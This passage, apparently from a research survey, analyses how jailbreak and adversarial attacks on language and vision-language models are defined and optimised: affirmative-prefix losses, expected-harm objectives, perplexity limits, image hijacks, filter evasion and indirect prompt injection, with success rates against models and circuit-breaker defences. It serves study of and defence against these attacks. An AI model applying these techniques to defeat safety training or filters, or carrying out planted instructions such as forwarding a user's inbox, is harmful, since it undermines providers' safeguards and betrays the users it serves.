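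The false claim, like replacing the cat with a dog, changes what the right response appears to be. But anyone looking at the new picture can see that it shows a dog, while the model has no way to verify who is typing. Excluding false claims from A(q) would leave out many realistic attacks, including many that use role-play or invented reasons. The developer instead has to decide how far the model should trust such claims, and a cautious choice will make it refuse some real locksmiths.

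A request to repeat supplied text also fits the usual view poorly, since the harmful output gives the attacker nothing new. OpenAI's rules partly allow for this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules classify dangerous information and sensitive personal data as restricted content, which a model may still transform when the user has supplied it. They prohibit sexual content involving minors even then. The same dangerous passage can therefore be a violation if the model supplies it but permissible if the model only translates the user's copy.

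A more accurate test would measure what the attacker has gained. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that evaluations should consider how much responses help an adversary infer dangerous information, rather than whether each output is dangerous. Repeated text would then add nothing to the measured harm, while a series of innocent-looking answers could add a lot if the attacker can assemble them into something forbidden, even though none of them is in H(q).

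To use this measure, an evaluator would have to estimate what the attacker already knew. The measure also does not suit abuse or other content that does harm without conveying information. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* also concedes that proper defences against this kind of leakage will inevitably make models less useful to ordinary users.

### Whom the attacker has to deceive

A pixel budget also helps to hide the attack, but a user who jailbreaks a chatbot in private has no need to hide it. Carlini and colleagues note that stricter limits may apply when the attacker is a third party who plants material for an honest user's model to process, such as an email with hidden instructions for an assistant that reads the user's inbox. The documentation for Microsoft's *content filter* also lists these two kinds of attack separately, as user prompt attacks and indirect attacks.

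Even when the attacker is a third party, the change seldom has to be invisible. In 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* looked for a real system that attackers could fool only with input indistinguishable from an original, and found no compelling case. In several of its examples, the attacker doesn't need to fool the people who see the altered input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate odd cropping because they want to watch the fight, so the pirate has to fool only the copyright detector. Someone who posts humiliating pictures of another person has to get past an automatic filter, but the pictures must still clearly show the victim. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

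A private jailbreak is most like the boxing match. The only person who reads the exchange wants it to succeed, and any remaining observer works for the provider or is one of its filters. The same reasoning gives different limits in other situations:

| Situation | Who might notice | What the input must look like |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | The provider | Anything that passes the provider's filters |
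| A third party hides instructions in a document | The user, if they open it | An ordinary document, or anything if nobody reads it |
| A third party posts an altered photograph | The user who passes it to a model | An ordinary photograph |

In the last case, the user has usually never seen the original photograph, so the altered version must not look suspicious but doesn't have to match the original. A small pixel budget is enough for this but stricter than necessary.

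These limits depend on the attacker's situation, not the goal. A third party may also want a forbidden output, for example by using an image to make an honest user's assistant produce abuse. The success set is then the same as for a jailbreak by the user, but the attacker again has to hide the attack. Conversely, a spammer who wants any error from a spam filter may write the message from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement.

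### Putting a limit back

Research on image attacks has a common standard in the pixel budget, but jailbreak research has nothing similar. Boreiko and colleagues note that some attacks produce gibberish while others produce fluent, persuasive prompts, and that each study reports its own mix of fluency, length, running time and number of queries. They propose a limit on how unnatural a prompt may be.

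To measure this, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The counts give the probability that one token follows another:

P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = count(w_(n−1), w_n) / count(w_(n−1))

They add one to every pair's count so that no pair has a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of text is the geometric mean of 1/P over its pairs. If each of the seven pairs in an eight-token stretch has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100, and rarer pairs push it up. The admissible set is then

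A = {x̃ : every eight-token stretch of x̃ has a perplexity below γ}

The threshold γ is chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The measure is a table of counts, so it does not depend on the model under attack, and anyone can see which pairs of words made a prompt fail.

The limit blocked almost all prompts from two attacks that search for effective strings of tokens when the attackers didn't account for it. Once Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the limit, most of the protection disappeared. The most effective attack, a random search over tokens, succeeded 89% of the time without the limit and 82% with it, averaged over ten models. The largest fall was on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 63%, while the rate on the newer Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 97% to 96%. An attack in which a language model rewrites the request succeeded 13% of the time with or without the limit, which is unsurprising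 because its prompts are already ordinary prose.

Boreiko and colleagues also report how much computation each attack uses, so attacks can be compared using the same amount of computation. The figures also help in judging practical risk, because a jailbreak poses little threat from an attacker who lacks the computing power to run it.

Neither limit keeps the success test fair, which is the main purpose of the pixel budget. A prompt made of common word pairs can still contain a false claim about the user or a passage for the model to repeat. The perplexity limit helps researchers compare attacks and see how well a filter that needs little compute can work, but someone still has to decide which fluent prompts count as real attacks.

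Rando and colleagues mention other artificial limits researchers could set, such as a prefix of fixed length or a bounded number of changes to a sentence. The field has mostly studied attackers with no limits instead. One defence of this choice is that real jailbreakers don't observe such rules. Rando and colleagues accept that argument for work that aims to expose real weaknesses, but for scientific understanding they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions. They do not expect even those to be easy, since robustness within a pixel budget remains an open problem after a decade of research.

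## Searching for jailbreaks with a fixed target, and what that misses

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the forbidden answers to a request, so an automated search needs something simpler to optimise. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose an affirmative prefix, a compliant opening that restates the request. For the pupil who wants an essay, it might be "Sure, here is an essay about the French Revolution". If s is the prefix and s_1 to s_m are its tokens, the attacker solves

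minimise −log p(s|x̃) = −∑ log p(s_t | x̃, s_<t) over x̃ ∈ A(q)

This is the loss of a targeted attack with target s. The goal is still a jailbreak, because the opening sentence is useless to the pupil without the essay that should follow.

Zou and colleagues expected that once a model started to comply, it would continue. This is plausible because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, and writers who announce an essay usually go on to write it.

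Using a prefix also means the attacker doesn't have to sum over more responses than anyone could list. p(s|x̃) is the total probability of every response that begins with s, but it is a product of only m factors, so the attacker can compute it without generating any text. The loss also has a gradient from the first step, even against a model that refuses every time.

### When the prefix loss picks the wrong input

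The probability of a harmful response has two parts, one for responses that begin with the prefix and one for all the others:

P(harmful) = P(s) · P(harmful | s) + (1 − P(s)) · P(harmful | not s)

The prefix loss measures only P(s). It would rank inputs correctly if responses that begin with the prefix were harmful equally often for every input, and if responses that begin differently were never harmful. Two invented inputs show how the ranking can be wrong when these conditions don't hold.

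| | Input e | Input f |
|---|---|---|
| Response begins with the prefix | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Harmful, if it begins with the prefix | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Harmful, if it begins in another way | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Probability of a harmful response** | 0.09 | **0.56** |
| Prefix loss | **0.11** | 1.61 |
| Ideal loss, −log P(harmful) | 2.41 | **0.58** |

With input e, the model nearly always gives the requested opening but then usually refuses. With input f, it seldom gives that opening but produces something harmful more than half the time. The prefix loss is much lower for e, even though most of the harm from f, 0.40 out of 0.56, comes from responses without the requested opening, which the loss counts as failures.

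A better search method would not help, because it would only pick e more reliably. Geisler and colleagues call this kind of objective inconsistent because a better value does not mean a stronger attack, so even an all-powerful optimiser might end up with an attack that fails. The mistake is also easy to overlook, because *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists checking for the target string among the common ways to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. By that test, e succeeds 90% of the time and f only 20%.

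Real models do behave like the one given input e. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, an optimised prompt led Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, to assign the prefix a probability of over 60%. That is a loss of about 0.5, which is low enough to guarantee that a model will begin with the prefix if it always takes the most probable token. Gemma began with the prefix but finished the response harmlessly.

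### Lower loss without more success

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, plotted the target loss of many attack prompts against whether each one had worked on Vicuna 13B, another open model. A high loss usually meant failure. At low losses, successes and failures overlapped too much to tell apart by their loss. But they identified successes by keyword matching, a crude test, so some of the overlap may come from mislabelled responses.

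*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2025; first posted December 2024) strengthens the case with 800 hand-labelled responses from four models, in which a lower loss did not reliably bring more success. Even when the researchers wrote the prefix into the model's reply, so that the model only had to continue from it, many responses failed.

Writing the prefix s into the reply in this second test sets P(s) to 1, the best any search could achieve. Any remaining failures therefore come from P(harmful | s), not from a weak search.

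Zhu and colleagues also sorted the results of their attacks into four groups. An incomplete response starts as the attacker wanted but lacks the substance, and an unfaithful one answers something other than the request. With the standard prefix, an attack that appends a suffix to the request gave these results:

| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
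| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack succeeded about as often on Llama 2 as on Gemma 2, but Llama 2 refused most of the time, while Gemma 2 hardly ever refused and mostly answered a different question. Strengthening the attack would therefore require solving a different problem for each model.

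A longer suffix lets the search reach a lower loss. On Llama 2, it doubled the success rate to 26.1%. Success hardly changed on the three newer models, going from 12.8% to 16.4% on Llama 3, from 16.8% to 16.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 11.2% to 9.5% on Gemma 2. An attacker with a longer suffix should do at least as well as before, so the extra optimization evidently made the target opening more likely without making a harmful response more likely.

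When the search generated the entire prompt and left out the original request, Gemma 2 refused less than 1% of the time. Success still fell to 7.4%, and 81.9% of the responses were unfaithful. In this version of the attack, only the prefix ties the response to the request, and it evidently does so poorly.

### Misspecified and overconstrained

Zhu and colleagues say the standard prefix has two faults. One is that it is "misspecified": a model can produce it and still not give a complete, faithful answer, so P(harmful | s) in the formula above is low. The incomplete and unfaithful responses in the table are failures of this kind, as are refusals that come after the prefix. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also reports that models often repeat the affirmative opening and then refuse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models either to avoid such openings or to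 correct themselves after giving one.

The prefix is also "overconstrained", because it requires exact wording that the model may rarely use. "Here's a short essay on the French Revolution" would suit the pupil as well as the target sentence, but it doesn't lower the loss. One unnatural word can raise the loss sharply. A prefix of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a loss of about 2.1. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.01 instead, the loss rises to about 6.6, and most of the search may go into making that token more likely. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NonTextual Target Attack* that Llama 3 usually opens its answers with a different word from the one in the standard prefix.

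Reducing one of these faults worsens the other. A short prefix does little to ensure that the model answers the actual request. A longer, more specific prefix does more, but the model is less likely to produce it.

### Better prefixes, and several at once

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose keeps the prefix loss but chooses the prefix for each model and request. They look for an s that scores well on

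log p(s|x_0) + w · log P(harmful | s)

where x_0 is the prompt at the start of the search and w is a weight. They estimate the second term by writing s into the reply and judging how the model continues. If w were 1, the sum would be the logarithm of the probability that a response begins with s and is harmful, which is the first part of the formula for P(harmful). Zhu and colleagues give the second term more weight. This makes sense if the search can be relied on to raise p(s|x̃) later but may do little about what comes after the prefix.

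They also allow several prefixes, s_1 to s_K:

minimise −log ∑ p(s_k|x̃) over x̃ ∈ A(q)

No prefix in the list may begin with another, so no response counts twice and the sum can't exceed 1. This objective replaces the forbidden set in the ideal objective with a small, computable set of responses.

The abstract reports that the new prefixes raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%, while the main text speaks of a rise from around 10% to as high as 70%. Both are correct, but they describe different attackers. These are the rates for Llama 3 in the revised version, with one prefix per request:

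| What the attacker writes | Standard prefix | Chosen prefix |
|---|---|---|
| A short suffix | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| A longer suffix | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| The whole prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% |

The abstract uses the last row. For attackers who write the whole prompt, the rates rose from 42.1% to 72.6% on Llama 2, from 47.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3.1 and from 7.4% to 51.2% on Gemma 2. With a second search method, the rate on Llama 3 rose from 5.2% to 77.9%. Zhu and colleagues used their own judge both to choose the prefixes and to measure success, which could inflate the results, but they report similar relative gains under three other judges.

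Choosing a better prefix mattered more than using several. With short suffixes, using several prefixes instead of one raised success from 45% to 60% on Llama 3.1 but changed it by no more than two points on the other three models. The new prefixes did not remove the misspecification. On Llama 3.1, one chosen prefix cut refusals from 48.3% to 18.0%, but many of the responses that replaced them were still useless to the attacker, as unfaithful responses rose from 18.1% to 33.0%.

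A fixed list of prefixes may also suit the prompt less and less as the search changes it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* therefore picks a new target in every round from the model's responses to the current prompt, scoring them on criteria that include harmfulness, relevance and usefulness. The model can produce such a target because it has already done so once.

Xie and colleagues keep a fixed harmful text but add the refusal to the objective. Let y⁻ be the harmful text, y⁺ the response the model gives to the plain request, and p_ref the probabilities of the model before its developer fine-tuned it. They minimise

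log [p(y⁺|x̃) / p_ref(y⁺|x̃)] − log [p(y⁻|x̃) / p_ref(y⁻|x̃)]

Each ratio measures how far fine-tuning has raised or lowered the probability of a response. In a well-trained model, fine-tuning should have made the refusal more likely and the harmful text less likely, which makes the difference positive. The attacker looks for a prompt that makes the difference close to zero or negative. They can lower this loss by making the refusal less likely, the harmful text more likely, or both.

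With one attempt per new request, prompts built on this objective succeeded 48.1% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with 19.5% for an earlier method that generates prompts similarly but targets only the harmful text. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 88.5% and 54.3%. On Llama 2, which is harder to attack, both methods rarely succeeded (4.8% and 1.0%).

### Expected harm over sampled responses

The expected-reward objective of Geisler and colleagues drops the fixed text altogether and asks how harmful the model's responses to x̃ are on average. To optimise it, they use a standard result from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE:

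∇ E[R(Y)] = E[R(Y) · ∇ log p(Y|x̃)]

Here R(Y) is the judge's score for the response Y, and the averages are over the model's responses to x̃. The formula needs no gradient through the judge, or through the choice of words. The attacker samples K responses, scores them and computes

∑ (R_i − average score of the other responses) · ∇ log p(y_i|x̃)

Suppose three samples score 0.9, 0 and 0. The harmful sample gets a weight of 0.9 and the other two get −0.45 each, so the search makes the harmful response more likely and the harmless ones less likely. The prefix loss is the special case where the only "sample" is the prefix and its score is always 1, whatever the model would really do.

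If all the samples are harmless, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. This usually happens at the start of an attack on a safety-trained model. To deal with it, Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that pushes the search away from harmless responses, and they include a ready-made compliant text, normally the old affirmative prefix, among the samples.

They then replaced the objective in Zou and colleagues' attack and kept its other settings. On 200 harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B.

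Their most quoted result concerns circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. According to the abstract, the new objective raised the success rate against a defended Llama 3 from 2% to 50%, but the ready-made text also changed. With the same affirmative prefix as before, the rate rose to 23%. It reached 50% when the ready-made text was instead a harmful response from an earlier successful attack on the undefended model, and that figure covers only the requests for which such a response existed.

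A fairer comparison appears in an appendix, where Geisler and colleagues combined both objectives with prefixes chosen by Zhu and colleagues' method:

| Objective and text | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix loss, standard prefix | 35% | 2% |
| Prefix loss, chosen prefix | 70% | 14% |
| Expected harm, standard prefix | 73% | 23% |
| Expected harm, chosen prefix | 81% | 48% |

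The 48% does not depend on selecting requests that had already worked, so the abstract's claim is close to right without that selection. In the table, the chosen prefix also doubled the success rate on the undefended model, which confirms Zhu and colleagues' main finding with a different judge and different requests. Against circuit breakers, the two improvements together do much better than either alone.

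Geisler and colleagues observed that a model defended with circuit breakers often begins to stutter late in a response, so some of the successful attacks on it may be of little use to an attacker. They also evaluated only one response per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable token. The objective averages over all responses, so an input can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

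Using the same judge to guide the attack and count its successes is a more serious concern, because the search can find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful. Geisler and colleagues used the same judge for both in the experiments above, and saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. Their second set of experiments provides a check, because it used a different search method guided by a smaller judge, with a separate judge for evaluation. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the guiding judge counted 96% of the attacks as successful, while the evaluation judge counted 70% on responses of the same length. For the prefix loss, which doesn't use a judge during the search, the figures were 66% and 58%. The larger gap for the judge-guided search, 26 points against 8, suggests that it did exploit its judge. The improvement was still real, since on full-length responses the evaluation judge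 counted 82% of attacks as successful for expected harm and 56% for the prefix loss.

Geisler and colleagues concede that the loss they compute in practice is not strictly consistent either. Each step uses up to four responses, some chosen deliberately rather than sampled, and the responses change during the search, so loss values from different steps are not fully comparable.

### Unsafe probability without a fixed text

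Huang and colleagues, whose paper they revised in 2026, state the goal even more directly:

maximise score(f(x̃)) over x̃ ∈ A(q)

Here f(x̃) is the model's response, and a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text scores it between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues present this as the first gradient-based attack without a target text. The earlier objective of Geisler and colleagues does not need a target text either, but Huang and colleagues do not cite it. If the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the two objectives are identical, because the average over responses is the score of that one response.

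Huang and colleagues call the score the "unsafe probability", but it is the scoring model's confidence that a particular response is unsafe. This differs from the chance that the attacked model will give an unsafe response, which also depends on how often each response comes up. If a prompt leads to a flagrantly harmful response only once in a hundred tries, that response gets a high score even though the chance of harm on any given try is low.

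Accepting any undesired output is an idea from untargeted attacks on classifiers, but it only partly applies to jailbreaks. An untargeted attacker only needs to know the right answer, whereas Huang and colleagues' attacker needs a model that recognises unsafe text and should score nonsense close to zero. Their attack drops the fixed wording but still has to define which responses count as success. These responses form a large set, much like the forbidden set of any other jailbreak.

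The score also ignores the request q, so a string of insults could score as highly as the phishing email the attacker asked for. Huang and colleagues rely on the admissible set to keep answers relevant. They define it as prompts that keep the meaning of the original request, but in practice they allow the request followed by any suffix up to a certain length. A suffix can change what a prompt asks for, so this restriction does not guarantee a relevant answer.

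#### What the proof assumes

The score of a finished text has no gradient with respect to the prompt, because the model's output is a sequence of separate tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the problem in two:

r* = the response with the highest score among all responses in Ω

x̃* = an admissible prompt for which f(x̃*) = r*

where Ω is the set of responses that some admissible prompt can produce. They prove that solving these problems in order also solves the original one. The argument is short. Since r* belongs to Ω, some prompt produces it. If another prompt did better, its response would also be in Ω and would have a higher score than r*, which contradicts the choice of r*.

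The proof treats prompts and responses as continuous. Each position holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", and the model passes on such mixtures without converting them to single tokens. This continuity ensures that a best response exists and gives the method gradients to follow. But a real prompt must consist of whole tokens, and rounding a mixture to the nearest tokens may change the response completely.

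A larger gap is that nobody knows the set Ω. The method replaces the condition that r must be in Ω with a penalty for moving too far from the meaning of the model's current response. It may therefore target a response that no prompt can produce, and the prompt that comes closest to it may not be a good one. For example, suppose three responses lie on a line. The responses at positions 1 and 4 are reachable and score 0.2 and 0.7. The response at position 2 scores 0.95, but no prompt produces it. If the penalty allows that response, the method targets position 2, and the nearest reachable response is at position 1, which scores only 0.2. The proof rules this out by assuming that r* is reachable.

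The second half of the method is also a targeted attack. In each round, the search holds r fixed and looks for a prompt that makes the model's output match it, so the computation still uses a fixed text even though the objective no longer includes one. Unlike Zou and colleagues' method, this one uses the scoring model to help choose the target and replaces the target as the search proceeds.

#### Dependence on the scoring model

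Huang and colleagues compared their attack with seven others on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3. The table gives their attack's success rate under each of five judges, next to the best rate among the other seven under the same judge.

| Judge | Their attack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring model that guided the search | 95% | 64% |
| A separate harm classifier | 97% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 78% |
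| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 52% |

The attack leads under every judge, so the choice of scoring model doesn't fully explain its success. But its lead is about 30 points under the two classifiers and only 4 to 12 points under the three general-purpose models. The headline claim that it beats the best gradient-based attacks by more than 40 points is based on the two classifiers' scores.

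Huang and colleagues also guided the search with three other scoring models and found almost the same success rates. They conclude that the method does not overfit to any one of them. But the same two classifiers judged these results, so all four scoring models may still share a tendency to flag text that stricter judges consider harmless.

### The case for keeping a fixed target

Researchers still use the prefix loss after several years of criticism, partly because computing it takes only one pass through the model. Expected harm requires generating responses, judging them and scoring much longer texts. Geisler and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds per step with the prefix loss and between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds with expected harm. Zhu and colleagues keep prefixes for a similar reason. An evaluator often has to read hundreds of tokens to recognise a harmful answer, and estimating how often one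 occurs takes many samples, while a prefix requires no sampling.

Steps that take little compute are an advantage only if enough of them make progress. With equal running time on Llama 3, expected harm did better than the prefix loss over most of the range Geisler and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues ran a prefix-based attack for 8.1 hours and obtained an average success rate of 52.5% under the two classifiers, compared with 96.0% for their own attack in 4.8 hours. The stricter judges would probably narrow that difference too, and the two attacks differ in more than their objectives.

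The argument about gradients is better. At the start of an attack, when every sampled response is a refusal, a fixed compliant text is one of the few things that can give the search a direction. Geisler and colleagues use such a text for this reason, and their results improved when the text was better. Adding a random sample to the prefix without their other changes brought no improvement.

To test where the prefix gradient is useful, one experiment used it only to suggest changes to the prompt, then used expected harm to choose which change to keep. This worked well, which surprised the researchers. Even random changes, when selected by expected harm, did much better than the original attack. The prefix loss therefore seems adequate for proposing candidates, and most of the original attack's weakness comes from using that loss to choose among them.

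Minimising the prefix loss can also produce inputs that do more than make the prefix likely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined over a thousand suffixes, each optimised to obtain an affirmative prefix for a single request to Gemma 2. Most of them worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Many also raised the success rate when the researchers had already written the affirmative prefix into the reply. The prefix can't become any more likely in that case, so these suffixes must also be raising P(harmful | s), which the loss does not measure. The wide range in their effectiveness fits this explanation, since the search would increase P(harmful | s) only by chance.

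An attacker who needs only one working prompt may find one by chance, by making many attempts that each take little compute and checking the actual responses. A harmful response is a success whichever loss led to it. But a developer who tests a defence with only the standard prefix loss could miss a successful attack. The circuit-breaker model withstood 98% of attacks that used this loss, yet another attack succeeds against it about half the time.

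## Attacks that fit more than one category

Targeted, untargeted and jailbreak attacks differ in which outputs count as success, but people often classify them by how the attacker makes the input. Ye and colleagues write that jailbreaks, unlike targeted and untargeted attacks, "often do not require adversarial perturbations", because a carefully worded prompt can exploit flaws in a model's safety training.

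### Jailbreaks with and without perturbations

A perturbation is a change to an existing input, usually a small one found by optimisation. Some jailbreaks use exactly that. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, collected 66 derogatory sentences, y_1 to y_66, and searched for an image that makes a model likely to produce them:

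minimise −∑ log p(y_i|x̃) over x̃ ∈ A

In some runs, the set of allowed images, A, contained only images that differed from a picture of a panda by no more than a perturbation budget. In others, A contained every possible image, and the search started from random noise. The researchers then paired each finished image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten responses to each instruction from MiniGPT-4, and judged the responses by hand. The table gives the percentage of responses that carried out the instruction.

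| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Budget of 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Budget of 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Budget of 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

Even the smallest budget raised the rate in every category, including the two that the 66 sentences did not cover. Like a prefix-based jailbreak, the attack uses a loss on fixed texts, but these texts are not the beginning of the answer the attacker wants.

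When the budget rose from 32/255 to 64/255, the measured rate in the last column fell by 20 points, even though a larger budget can't lower the best achievable rate. The search minimises the loss on the 66 sentences, and an image that does better on those may do worse on other requests. Chance may also have contributed. The figures in that column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the category had only three instructions.

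Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, found a similar pattern on LLaVA with 100 harmful requests. The success rate was 4% with an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower. It rose to 8% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, 76% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255, but was only 64% with no limit. They suspect that the less restricted images were fitted so closely to the compliant opening they were trained to produce that the model gave the opening and never answered the request.

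The attacks without a budget also show that an attacker can optimise an image without perturbing an existing one. An image that starts as random noise has no original to stay close to, but the attacker still computes every pixel from the model's gradients. Qi and colleagues point out that a jailbreak image need not look harmless, so the small perturbation limits that many defences assume no longer apply.

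Attackers can also cause ordinary errors without optimising anything. In one attack that Ye and colleagues list as untargeted, a vision-language model suggests words that resemble the object in a picture, and the attacker writes one of them onto the picture to confuse the model's classification. But an attacker who writes "wolf" across a photograph of a dog and counts only the answer "wolf" as success has a targeted goal. Plain text in a document can also serve a targeted goal. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports demonstrations in which planted text made a system respond with information the attacker had specified. Jailbreakers use written words too. Another attack that Ye and colleagues describe turns a forbidden instruction into a picture of text, because safety measures that work on typed text often miss the same words in an image.

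Optimised noise and writing are not always clearly distinct. When Bailey and colleagues optimised square patches to work anywhere in an image, recognisable objects and pieces of text appeared in the patches, although they had not tried to produce either.

In their survey, Ye and colleagues list 28 methods for attacking finished models and mark 17 of them as jailbreaks. Six of the 17 rely on prompt design alone. The other eleven use images optimised on the model under attack or on a substitute, sometimes combined with prompts. Research on vision-language models favours images, but most chatbot users can't compute gradients and have to rely on wording. In practice, therefore, jailbreaks often rely on prompt design alone, although most of those in the survey do not.

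A jailbreak is defined by its success set, whereas perturbations belong to the admissible set, so a jailbreak can use a perturbation but usually doesn't need one. Defining jailbreaks by the absence of a perturbation would wrongly exclude Qi and colleagues' perturbed panda image, which made a model give forbidden answers. It would also wrongly include a remark about sleeping cats that makes a model get its sums wrong.

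### A filter with two labels

Many services run a filter that labels each prompt "safe" or "unsafe". For a harmful prompt, the only wrong label is "safe", so S = {safe} for both the targeted and the untargeted attacker, as with a malware detector. Their losses also lead to the same search. Let z be the filter's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and let p be the probability it gives "unsafe".

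- The untargeted attacker raises −log p, which changes at a rate of −(1 − p) as z grows.
- The targeted attacker lowers −log(1 − p), which changes at a rate of p as z grows.

Both attackers therefore push z down. If p is 0.99, one gradient is 99 times as large as the other, but a method that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same step for either goal.

Getting past the filter is not yet a jailbreak. The prompt also has to reach a language model that understands it and complies, so the success set for the whole system is

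S = {the filter outputs "safe" and the response is in H(q)}

The admissible set can include any rewording of the prompt, but a prompt scrambled beyond recognition may pass the filter and get a useless reply.

The two goals also stop coinciding when the filter has more labels. Suppose it sorts harmful prompts into fraud, violence and other types, and blocks them all. An untargeted attack succeeds if the filter labels a fraudulent request "violence", but the service still blocks the request. The jailbreaker needs the label "safe", so their attack on the filter is targeted.

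### Image hijacks

Bailey and colleagues wanted one image that would control a model's replies whatever the user typed. Their target is a behaviour B, a rule that assigns a desired output to every user message c. When that output is a text, the search is

minimise −∑ log p(B(c) | x̃, c) over x̃ ∈ A

where the sum runs over a large collection of messages. They tested the images on messages that they had left out of the search. An ordinary targeted attack is the special case in which B(c) is the same string for every c.

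They used this method for four behaviours, with a different test of success for each:

| Behaviour | What counts as success for message c | 4/255 | 8/255 | No budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed sentence with a link | Exactly that sentence | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Leak the user's message | A valid email command that contains c | 80% | 73% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | A reasonable attempt at the request c | 76% | 92% | 64% |
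| Assert a false fact | An answer consistent with the Eiffel Tower being in Rome | 0% | 5% | 85% |

The leak doesn't fit the usual definition of a targeted attack, because the attacker can't fix the output in advance when it has to contain a message the user hasn't written yet. The attacker instead fixes a rule that gives a separate success set S(c) for each message. This is still much closer to a targeted attack than to an untargeted one, because any error in the command's format could make the command fail.

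The false-fact attack has a looser target. Nobody could write out how a model should answer every question if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, so Bailey and colleagues gave the model a text prompt asserting the move and recorded the probabilities it then assigned to each token. They optimised the image to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. The sampled text alone would give the search very little information, because the model names the same capital of the United States with or without the prompt. The resulting images did more than make the model repeat a sentence, since it named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. The test had only 20 questions, so the 5% in the table is a single answer.

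For the jailbreak, the ideal target output B(c) is the answer the model would have given before safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier version, so Bailey and colleagues used an affirmative prefix instead. They used the same algorithm for a targeted attack, a jailbreak and two goals that fit neither label well.

The admissible sets also differ, partly because some attackers have to hide the attack from an honest user and partly because some control only part of the input. For example, an attacker who controls one picture on a web page may be able to change only part of a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues modelled this with a square patch in a fixed position. A patch covering 7% of the pixels made the model produce the fixed sentence 95% of the time but leak the message only 4% of the time. The admissible set was the same in both cases, so the 91-point difference came from changing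 the success set.

### Instructions planted by a third party

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where a model will read them. The important case here is the indirect one, in which a third party hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that an honest user's assistant later processes. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The full input consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request u and the document d̃, of which the attacker chooses only d̃:

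A = {(developer's instructions, u, d̃) : d̃ is a document the attacker can plant}

S contains the outputs and actions that carry out the planted instruction j, which can be any instruction. If j is to output a fixed sentence, the attack is targeted. If j is to produce content the model should refuse, the attack is a jailbreak. j can also be unobjectionable in itself, such as an instruction to recommend the attacker's product. A model might properly give the same recommendation to someone who asked for an advertisement, but here it is wrong because the user asked for something else.

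Prompt injection is a way to deliver an attack rather than a fourth goal. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect injection as a way to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or steal private data. They define a jailbreak as something a user does directly, but they also list jailbreaking among the techniques available to a third party. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, treat adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning as four separate types. Their formulas give adversarial attacks a loss and a budget, but require only that a jailbreak produce harmful text and that a prompt injection produce text the attacker chose. Producing chosen text is also the goal of a targeted attack, so the formulas distinguish prompt injection from targeted attacks by method, not by aim.

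A planted instruction often, but not always, makes the response wrong from the user's point of view. Vassilev and colleagues note that a hijacked agent (a model that can use software tools) may carry out the attacker's task in addition to the user's. For example, an assistant could summarise an inbox correctly while forwarding it to a stranger. S therefore has to include actions as well as text, because the summary belongs to C(u), the set of acceptable answers, and a test that checked only the summary would miss the forwarding.

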